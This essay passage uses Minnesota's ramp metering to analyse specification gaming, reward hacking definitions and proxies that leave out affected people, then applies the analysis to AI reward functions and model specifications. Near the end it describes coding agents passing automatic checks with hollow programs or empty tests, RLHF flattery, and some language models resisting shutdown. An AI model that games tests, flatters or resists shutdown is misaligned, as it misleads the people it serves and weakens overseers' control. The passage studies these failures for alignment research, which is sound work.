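In the simulation, ZONE had less total delay than the gentler method that replaced it on all six afternoons. This may be a fairer comparison than one with no metering, since most drivers wanted gentler metering rather than none. ZONE's outcome was worse only by standards that give extra weight to ramp waits, short trips or local streets.

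### What the designers intended

The last premise is the weakest. Levinson writes on Streets.mn that the engineers knew about the long waits and accepted them, and that MnDOT's staff were unhappy with the change in outlook that followed the shutdown. If he is right, many of MnDOT's engineers did not want their objective corrected, whereas researchers whose robot arm flips a block instead of stacking it want to correct the reward.

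However, the engineers intended the waits only as part of a trade-off meant to reduce total delay. In half of the corridor and peak combinations that the evaluators studied, ramp queues added more time than the mainline saved. Nobody at MnDOT is on record as wanting that, or queues across junctions. The premise is therefore true of those results but false of the 20-minute waits at the centre of the dispute.

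### Five notions that are easy to confuse

A bad result from a ramp meter is not always specification gaming. The table separates it from four related notions.

| Notion | What defines it | Metering example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Behaviour meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose | A rule limits waits on the ramp to four minutes. The controller releases 600 cars an hour from a ramp that holds 40 and leaves the rest of the queue in the street, where nobody times it |
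| Misspecified objective | The written objective does not express what its authors want, whether or not a system exploits it | A 1999 Minnesota bill called for a study of freeway traffic and did not mention the ramp waits that had annoyed drivers |
| Contested objective | People understand the objective and disagree about whether it is right | An operator minimises total travel time, and drivers at the few ramps with long queues object |
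| External cost | People outside an arrangement bear some of its cost | A bus on the local street is stuck behind cars waiting for the motorway |
| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking a goal once people make it a target | High mainline speed goes with short trips in unmetered traffic, but closing the ramp also produces high speed |

Several of these can be true of one meter, but they need different remedies. A better-written objective can fix gaming or misspecification, but it can't settle a dispute about what the objective should achieve. Zhang and Levinson call the goal of minimising total travel time "purely efficiency-oriented". Even if an engineer specifies that goal perfectly, a driver at the slowest ramp can still reject it.

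### Testing metering against unmetered traffic

The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues replaces the question of intention with a comparison. For Minnesota, the natural base policy is unmetered traffic. The first condition, a positive correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, has an exact form:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) ÷ its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) ÷ its standard deviation], with r > 0

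Suppose the mainline speeds on three unmetered evenings are 40, 50 and 60 miles an hour, and the total delays are 270, 90 and 120 vehicle-hours, respectively. If the true reward is the negative of total delay, its correlation with speed, r, is about 0.78. Speed is then a reasonable but imperfect proxy for low delay.

The second condition is that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also call a proxy "hackable" if a policy that maximises it can earn less true reward than the base policy. In the worked example with a bottleneck of 4,000 vehicles an hour, mainline speed is hackable because one way to maximise it is to close the ramp, which causes 525 vehicle-hours of delay, compared with 267 without a meter. Peak-hour flow through the bottleneck is not hackable there, because the policy that maximises it also has the least delay. Minnesota's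 objective was closer to flow than to speed, which is one reason its meters did not behave like the simulated agents.

The next table applies the second condition to Minnesota with different choices of true reward. Most of the figures come from Cambridge Systematics. The result by trip length comes from Levinson and Zhang, and the simulated fuel figure combines two comparisons by Michalopoulos and colleagues.

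| True reward | Effect of metering compared with none | Worse than unmetered traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Total travel time | 25,121 hours a year saved | No |
| Dollar value of all measured effects | $40.0 million a year gained | No |
| The same, with ramp time valued 1.7 times as highly | $11.8 million a year lost | Yes |
| Fuel use, official estimate | 5.5 million gallons a year more | Yes |
| Fuel use, simulation of six afternoons | 31 to 57 per cent less | No |
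| Time on Highway 169 trips of three exits or fewer | Longer | Yes |
| Time on longer Highway 169 trips | Shorter | No |
| Streets free of ramp queues | Spillback at more ramps | Yes |

Metering's effect on fuel use probably isn't reward hacking under this definition, even though fuel is the only category in the official benefit table that metering made worse. One of the definition's two conditions fails whether fuel use rises or falls with speed. If cars burn more fuel as they go faster, as the evaluators assumed, high speed goes with high fuel use in unmetered traffic too, so speed was never a reasonable proxy for saving fuel. If stop-and-go driving wastes fuel instead, speed is a reasonable proxy, but metering probably saved fuel, as the simulation and studies elsewhere found. (The simulated savings are far larger than those in the other studies, so only their direction is credible.)

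Short trips are a better candidate. Without meters, people making short trips sit in the same jam as everyone else, so a faster mainline helps them. With meters, the mainline was faster but their trips took longer. Both conditions therefore hold, and the system hacked its proxy, if the true reward is these people's travel time, but not if it is the travel time of everyone on the road. The definition is precise once someone specifies the true reward, but people in Minnesota disagreed about what that was.

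### A stricter definition

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This requires comparing every possible policy with every other. Laidlaw and colleagues' later definition compares one policy with a fixed baseline, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it as less strict.

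In the worked example, peak-hour flow is unhackable if the operator can choose only closure, metering or no meter, because among these options more flow always means less delay. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs of objectives always exist when the set of policies is finite.

The result changes if the operator can mix policies. Suppose the operator meters the ramp on three days of the working week and closes it on two. Average peak-hour flow rises from 3,800 vehicles with no meter to 3,840, but average delay also rises, from 267 vehicle-hours to 285. Skalse and colleagues show that some mixture will nearly always raise the proxy and lower the true reward, because rewards add up in proportion to how often each situation occurs. The only exceptions are when the proxy is the true reward on a different scale or when one of the two rewards is constant.

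By this standard, almost any objective that MnDOT could have chosen was hackable. Mainline travel time certainly was, because it ranked Minnesota's rule above Zhang and Levinson's more efficient one in their simulation of Highway 169. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this standard unrealistic and use a less strict one, under which neither rule hacked its proxy because both beat no metering. The stricter standard is still useful as a warning that a proxy can mislead an operator who is choosing between two good systems.

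### Misspecification as a failed expectation

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines misspecification without using a true reward. It starts from what the person writing the objective expects to happen, expressed as limits on how often the system should be in certain situations. For example, an operator might expect the ramp queue to extend into the street for zero per cent of the peak. The operator then picks an objective that would meet all these expectations if the world worked as he believes. The objective is misspecified if a policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates at least one of the expectations.

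Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches will approve only rewards that make the agent press the unsafe one, because a reward that led it to safety would look like a mistake to her. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that is correct both in her picture of the task and in reality, even though her expectation, that the agent ends up safe, is the same in both.

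MnDOT's engineers were in a similar position when they took higher flow and speed as proof of less total delay. That belief was apparently false on Interstate 94 westbound in the afternoon, so an engineer who held it would have approved the objective and been wrong about its result. This is the strongest evidence that, by MnDOT's own standard, the objective was misspecified.

Drivers' failed expectation of a short wait is weaker evidence of gaming, because an expectation can fail without any system exploiting a flaw. The account also concerns the expectations of whoever writes the objective, and the drivers did not write it. Counting their expectations would turn a theory about mistakes into one about whom the designers should serve.

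### Three imaginary meters

Suppose an engineer sets a metering rule that puts through traffic first, knowing and accepting that some ramp drivers will wait 20 minutes. Those waits are not specification gaming, because the rule does what she intended. After she retires, her successor keeps the rule because he believes it minimises everyone's total delay, which on this road it does not. Drivers wait as long as before, but the rule now fails to achieve what the person in charge intends. Traffic data alone therefore cannot show whether a meter is a case of specification gaming. MnDOT's engineers resembled both people, since they knowingly accepted the waits and were sometimes wrong about total delay.

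If a meter never turned green because its only objective was mainline speed, that would be specification gaming on almost any account. The designers could not have intended this result, since nobody installs a traffic signal to close a ramp, and the ramp drivers would never arrive. The simulated car that stops and never merges is an equivalent case.

Taken alone, ZONE's balance of traffic in and out could also require keeping the ramp meters red. In the earlier example, if 5,000 vehicles an hour arrived on the mainline instead of 4,000, there would be no room left for cars from the metered ramps. In practice the meters kept releasing cars, and even the longest waits ended. That difference matters less to a driver who gives up after ten minutes, because they would leave a 20-minute queue just as they would leave a permanent red light.

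Finally, suppose every driver would accept a metering system before knowing which ramp he will use. In the worked example, a driver equally likely to be any of the 6,800 would expect to lose 1.1 minutes with metering and 2.4 without. With metering, he would have about one chance in ten of waiting at a ramp, for 11.5 minutes on average. If he accepts those odds and ends up at the bad ramp, he may regret the result, but he can hardly say that the system has defeated its purpose.

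It is uncertain whether everyone would accept. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both asked what people would choose without knowing their own position, and reached different conclusions. Harsanyi's approach favours metering because it gives the better average. Rawls's favours no metering because the longest delay is under seven minutes without it and 20 minutes with it. Commuters also use the same ramp every day, so 11.5 minutes a day adds up to 44 hours over 230 working days.

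Minnesota's drivers had even less reason to agree unanimously, because metering there barely changed average travel time. Its main benefits were fewer crashes and more predictable trips. Even if every driver had consented, the agreement would not have covered bus passengers on local streets, so the harm to them would have remained.

### The label that fits best

Minnesota's ramp metering is best described as a case of a contested objective. During the shutdown, many drivers concluded that traffic was worse without meters, yet support for the old system fell. If the dispute had been a misunderstanding about what the meters achieved, the shutdown should have raised support. Drivers could see the benefit and still think that MnDOT was making people wait too long on the ramps.

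"Misspecified objective" fits a smaller part of the record, the corridors where metering increased the total delay it was supposed to reduce. "External cost" fits the blocked streets. Goodhart's law applies to using mainline speed as the measure of success, since a meter can raise that speed by moving the delay somewhere nobody counts it.

The best case for calling it specification gaming anyway treats the public as the designer and MnDOT's engineers as part of the optimiser. The engineers worked for the public, which never agreed to 20-minute waits. On this view, they pursued mainline flow after it had stopped matching what the public wanted, and they resisted the outside analysis that might have shown this. Their acceptance of the waits would then be no defence, because an optimiser's indifference to harm is what makes a flawed objective dangerous. The remedy also looks like a repair to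 a reward function. MnDOT kept throughput as the objective and, as Michalopoulos and colleagues describe, added the missing constraint on waiting.

This argument would succeed if the meters had defeated a purpose the public had settled on. The surveys show wide support for changing the system, but not for any particular trade between ramp waits and mainline speed. The repair made such a trade. In the simulation by Michalopoulos and colleagues, it cut ramp delay but raised total delay, so some drivers gained at the expense of others.

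## People and limits missing from AI reward functions

Minnesota's metering is a useful case for people who design AI reward functions, even if "specification gaming" is the wrong name for it. The meters' objective counted one group of drivers and ignored another on the same road. An AI system can likewise ignore people whom its designers left out of its reward function.

### The omitted-party argument

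Suppose two groups share a scarce resource, and a system can move it from one group to the other. If the system's objective counts only one group, taking from the other never lowers the system's score and often raises it. The harder the system optimises, the more it tends to take. Its own figures will not show the harm, because they cover only the group that benefits.

Minnesota's ramp meters moved millions of hours of delay a year from the mainline to the ramps. Anyone measuring delay only on the mainline would have seen the time saved there but not the time added on the ramps.

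The argument describes a tendency with exceptions. A system may increase the supply of a scarce resource as well as redistribute it, as a ramp meter does when it prevents a capacity drop. The interests of the two groups may also coincide. For example, an objective that counts vehicles ignores the passengers on a motorway bus, but they still gain when the mainline speeds up.

### A formal version

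Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this argument. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L:

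true utility = U(s₁, …, s_L)

proxy utility = V(s₁, …, s_J)

possible states: C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0

Here s₁ is the amount of the first attribute, and C measures how much of the available resources a state of the world requires. U and C rise with every attribute, and V rises with every attribute it includes. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose one of the missing attributes were still above its floor. The machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy score, so the machine had not finished optimising.

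Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a true utility of 17.6. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility first rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at their floor of zero. The proxy score rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1.

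A floor of zero limits the loss in this example, but their second theorem covers lower floors. For any level of utility, however bad, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, full optimisation of the proxy ends at or below that level. The theorem requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that states of the world pushed too far in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. The tenth hour saved for one group is worth less than the first, while the group that loses out may be harmed more by each further hour.

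### Road capacity as the scarce resource

For a ramp meter, the two attributes could be time saved for mainline drivers and for ramp drivers, with the bottleneck's capacity as the shared resource. In the worked example, the bottleneck can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, and 3,600 arrive on the mainline in the peak hour. An operator who counts only mainline delay has no use for the remaining capacity, so 400 ramp vehicles can enter. If 4,000 or more vehicles arrived on the mainline, every ramp vehicle admitted would delay a mainline driver, so the operator would admit none.

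An operator who judges success by mainline speed can always do better, because traffic moves slightly faster with each car that stays off the road. The theorems assume this kind of objective, where more resources always allow a higher score. An objective that can be fully satisfied is less dangerous to the people it leaves out.

The harm also depends on how much the omitted people can lose. Suppose the operator closes the ramp for the peak hour and all 600 ramp drivers take local streets. If the detour adds 10 minutes to each trip, they lose 100 vehicle-hours in total. Without a meter, all drivers together lose 267. Closing the ramp therefore reduces total delay, leaving aside any delay to other people on those streets. It is worse than no meter only if the detour adds more than about 27 minutes to each trip. Drivers with a good alternative route can lose much less than those without one.

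Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if some floor were low enough, and real floors may be higher. In his example, true utility is the sum of two amounts, x and y, and the proxy counts only x. Full optimisation of the proxy leaves x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This is worse than a starting point of 3 and 3, but slightly better than one of 2 and 2, which wastes some of the available resources. An unmetered motorway with a capacity drop resembles the wasteful starting point, which helps to explain how a meter that ignores the ramp can still do some good.

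Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility with a lower limit, although a proxy can fail with such a utility too. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this holds, optimising the proxy fully makes things worse than doing nothing. For a ramp meter, the practical test is whether traffic would be worse with the ramp closed than with no meter. In the worked example, traffic would be worse if the drivers queue, but not if they have a ten-minute detour.

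### When the losers do not hold the controls

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one person with several concerns and leave combining several people's preferences to later work. Neth allows the attributes to be the well-being of different people, assuming that gains and losses can be compared between them. He compares the omitted attributes to people with no representative in a negotiation over a fixed supply of resources. A reasonable settlement would still leave them with something.

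Treating attributes as people weakens one of the remedies in the original model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular intervention can keep a machine useful. At each interval, the person sees the current state and either changes the proxy or switches the machine off. The best new proxy includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. It might leave out ramp delay when waits are two minutes but would include it when waits are 20 minutes.

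This works in the model because the person who intervenes also suffers the loss. In Minnesota, the engineers who controlled the meters already knew about the long waits, but it was the ramp drivers who had to wait. An AI company that gets most of its feedback from paying customers could likewise update its reward function often and never hear from the people its customers affect.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the question of whose interests a system serves as a separate source of failure. LaCroix extends the economic idea of a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts, to people whom an AI system affects. A system can have a well-written objective and be easy to inspect, yet serve one group of principals at the expense of others. He concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, because engineering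 cannot determine whose interests should count.

### Counting everyone at the wrong rate

Including every affected group in the objective may not be enough, as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rate. Such a proxy always leads to a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, but of all such states, it may be the one people like least. In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, the agent serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

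Still, the worked example shows that including everyone does some good. If the operator counts mainline delay and gives ramp delay any positive weight, closing the ramp can never be the best choice, because metering keeps the mainline equally free of delay and saves ramp drivers 400 vehicle-hours compared with closure. A badly chosen weight can lead the operator to switch the meter off. If the operator counts mainline speed instead of mainline delay, a small enough weight on ramp delay could make closure the best choice.

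Checking that a proxy agrees with people in most situations is not enough to make it safe either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. If an agent valued the other three settings exactly as people do but rated the crash above them, a strong optimiser would choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, such a proxy exists for any required level of agreement short of perfect.

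These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in one of their proofs as not particularly natural. They suggest limiting how hard a system optimises, for example with a quantilizer, which picks from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. Like regularisation, this keeps a system away from extreme behaviour without requiring its designer to list everyone it might harm.

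### Gamed tests and omitted people in language models

When a language model exploits its reward, the remedy depends on who is harmed. An agent that must write a program and pass an automatic check may write a hollow program that passes in an absurd way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) counts 2,243 runs in this category. Similarly, an agent that must maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line of code without checking whether the code works.

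In these cases, the person who asked for the program loses out, even though the objective was supposed to serve them. The designers used a weak test, but they did not forget anyone. They can fix the problem with a better test, at least until an agent finds another flaw.

Another example in the same paper is closer to ramp metering: an agent that must make a program fast produces code that is hard to maintain. If the person who asked for speed also maintains the program, the objective omits something that person cares about. If another team maintains it, the agent has made more work for people whose interests the objective does not include, and a more accurate speed test would not help them.

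A similar distinction applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method relies on the assumption that ratings collected in a controlled setting reflect what later users want. The chatbot's answers become more useful at first, but too much optimisation makes them less useful even as the reward model's scores keep rising.

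This failure harms the users the designers meant to serve. So does flattery, which Neth attributes to training on what users like. But even a reward model that predicted users' wishes perfectly could leave out other people's interests. Suppose a user wants a letter of complaint about a neighbour. A rater gives the letter a high score because it is clear and persuasive. The rater may object if the letter is obviously cruel but can't tell whether it is true, and the neighbour never sees or rates it.

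Recommendation systems offer better evidence of harm to outsiders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite research linking systems that optimise engagement to clickbait, addiction, misinformation and polarisation. Addiction mainly harms the user, but misinformation and polarisation also affect people who never used the system. For language models, there is more direct evidence that agents game tests than that training shifts harm onto outsiders, a concern based largely on how designers collect ratings.

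### What published specifications provide for other people

Besides using ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents are relevant to people who don't use the models.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Two of the remaining values cover other people. "Care" includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, and harm minimisation includes the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users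 or others".

The specification therefore includes outsiders, whereas ZONE's balance of traffic leaves out the ramp queue. But the model is only meant to consider outsiders, not take instructions from them as it does from users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends limiting the role of the model's own view of the public good. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people.

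This argument is serious because a model that weighed everyone's interests for itself might overrule users who had done nothing wrong. Accepting it, however, leaves outsiders dependent on how strictly OpenAI draws the boundaries and how well its models apply "care". Care as a general value does not determine how much to inconvenience a user to spare someone else a loss, just as a promise to consider ramp drivers would not determine how many minutes they wait.

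Examples could make this clearer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases where a user gains and a bystander loses are often difficult.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* discusses a more general choice between clear rules and good judgement. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly, but the people who write them cannot anticipate every situation. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to act well in all circumstances.

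A rule protects outsiders only if its author thought of them. Judgement can protect people nobody thought of, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a model used it. Minnesota's drivers could use a watch to check a four-minute limit on waits, but they had no comparable way to check a promise of considerate treatment.

### Adding constraints

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty to choosing the right ones. This objection is especially strong when the designer has overlooked some of the people affected. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may not mention an outcome they want to avoid because they wrongly believe it is impossible. For example, an engineer who thinks a ramp is too long to fill will not write a rule against blocking the street.

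A broad constraint avoids the need to list everything the reward function leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a machine that must leave unchanged every attribute its proxy doesn't mention, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the worked example, ramp drivers don't wait at all without a meter, so a rule that they must never be worse off would forbid metering and leave total delay at 267 vehicle-hours. The constraint protects the existing distribution of delay, whether or not it is fair or efficient. A compromise is to cap the wait at a limit that someone has to choose.

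In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose relying on social norms. They compare a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every situation. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, people still take into account what their community considers wrong. A worker whose only instruction was to keep the motorway moving would probably know not to leave cars standing across a junction. They argue that AI systems need a similar ability to count an action's wrongness against it, even when nobody wrote down a rule. This could protect outsiders from harms that most people condemn, but it would not resolve a dispute like Minnesota's, where people disagreed about what was fair.

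Disputed weights should at least be easy to change. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways of building a system. One trains it with people's preferences already in the objective. The other trains it only to predict accurately, and applies the preferences afterwards with a threshold:

act if the predicted probability ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

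Suppose a program predicts whether a ramp queue will reach the street. Releasing cars unnecessarily causes 20 vehicle-hours of delay, and failing to prevent spillback causes 80. The meter should speed up when the predicted probability is at least 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20 per cent. If the city later persuades the operator that spillback causes 180 vehicle-hours of delay, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and nobody has to retrain the program.

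Gans shows that, under certain conditions, training on fixed preferences also discards information that would be useful if the preferences changed. He extends the point to human feedback, which can tie a language model to one fixed set of priorities. If preferences are instead applied after training, through a threshold, someone has to apply that threshold correctly. When that is too demanding, building the preferences in can work better. Either way, the omitted party still has to persuade someone to change the threshold or the built-in preferences.

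### Publishing the objective

Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, public documents in which designers record what a learning system optimises and the assumptions behind it, then update the record as the system changes. A report on ZONE might have stated that the rule aimed to keep the mainline flowing, had no term for the ramp queue, and used multipliers that engineers had set from experience. Drivers, cities and researchers could then have argued about the objective without first having to work out what it was.

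But documentation can leave out the same people as the reward function, because an author who has never thought of the people on a blocked street will not list them as missing. A fixed list of groups to consider, like the rows in Levinson's equity impact statement, would help, especially if people outside the organisation drew it up.

Publication also doesn't give readers any power. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that Claude's Constitution is in practice a tool for alignment, not a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability. It suggests that such documents should engage more explicitly with human rights principles and established business practices. Minnesota shows the same weakness, since its engineers stated their priorities openly and drivers still waited at the meters until the legislature intervened.

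A specification describes how a model should behave, but the reward function used in training may not match it. A company may sincerely promise to care for the people affected and then train a model on ratings that rarely reflect harm to them. To be useful to outsiders, a report would have to describe the scores and data used in training as well as the intended behaviour.

### Switching the system off

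Minnesota's shutdown resembles a strategy that Neth calls "chill optimization". People let a system optimise the best proxy they have, stop it when things get worse, improve the proxy and start again. They need to be able to tell whether the overall result is getting better or worse, but they don't need a full statement of what they value.

A trial that judges a system by the system's own measure will miss the people whom that measure leaves out. A study of freeway traffic alone, like the one in Minnesota's 1999 Senate bill, would have missed the waits on the ramps. Similarly, an AI company that withdrew a chatbot for a month and surveyed only its users would miss everyone else the chatbot affected.

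Neth raises two further problems, both of which affected the Minnesota study. A system's effects may appear slowly, and something else, such as the weather, may cause a change that seems to come from the system. A partial shutdown would handle the second problem better. For example, a city that uses a program to direct police patrols could suspend it in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare crimes, arrests and complaints in the two halves.

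A trial can also harm people, as when crashes increased during Minnesota's shutdown, and it does not show what a better objective could achieve.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, being able to switch a machine off is a safeguard only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it could do unlimited damage before the next check, the safest plan would be never to switch it on. To get a useful result, they assume that the machine never wastes resources and that there is a limit to how fast it can change the world. A ramp meter easily satisfies the second assumption, since its queue grows by a few cars a minute.

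### Where the comparison with ramp meters breaks down

The omitted-party argument applies only when people share a resource. Many AI tasks do not involve one, which considerably narrows the lesson from metering. When a chatbot explains a proof to a student, for example, nobody else has to lose anything. The argument does apply when a system divides attention, money, jobs or public services, or when it acts for one side in a negotiation.

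Language models also reach decisions differently from ZONE, which could account for a blocked junction only through a rule that an engineer had written. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about harm and obligation, so it may avoid injuring a bystander even if no term in its reward protects one. An omission from the reward is therefore weaker evidence of bad behaviour in a language model than in a traffic controller. The omission is still a concern, because further training on the reward could weaken habits that the reward does not support.

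The lesson is more worrying for AI systems whose effects people can't see. Minnesota's drivers knew they were waiting, but someone whose job application an automated system ranks too low may never learn that the system existed. People in that position can't complain about the system, so its designers get no sign that their objective has left anyone out.

The ramp drivers were numerous, and many of them voted in the same state. They also had a legislature that could order an investigation, though three years passed between the first bill and the shutdown order. People affected by an AI system may live in many countries and have no common institution to appeal to. In predictive policing, an example LaCroix gives, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system.

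MnDOT could switch all its meters to flashing yellow in a day, but stopping a widely used AI system would disrupt everyone who depends on it, which gives its owner a reason to delay. The system might also resist. Neth notes some evidence of current language models resisting shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. OpenAI's revised specification includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). This principle matters for outsiders too, because a successful complaint achieves little if nobody can stop the system.

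The engineers said they were putting mainline traffic first, so their critics knew what to object to. Nobody can read a learned reward model in the same way, because its priorities are spread over a very large number of parameters, and this makes omissions harder to find. But the Minnesota dispute lasted for years even though the objective was public, so making AI objectives easier to read would not be enough by itself.

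Finally, ZONE was a weak optimiser that could not discover new ways to favour the mainline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this kind of weakness provides protection, because causing serious damage requires competence. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid works as well as before, and if it acts at random, it will probably cause only small problems.

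Marklund and colleagues also note that most known reward hacking is harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. Their result concerns an objective that stays fixed while capabilities grow, whereas Minnesota changed its objective after the shutdown. The danger to people an objective leaves out therefore grows if systems become more capable faster than those people can get the objective changed. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces good results.
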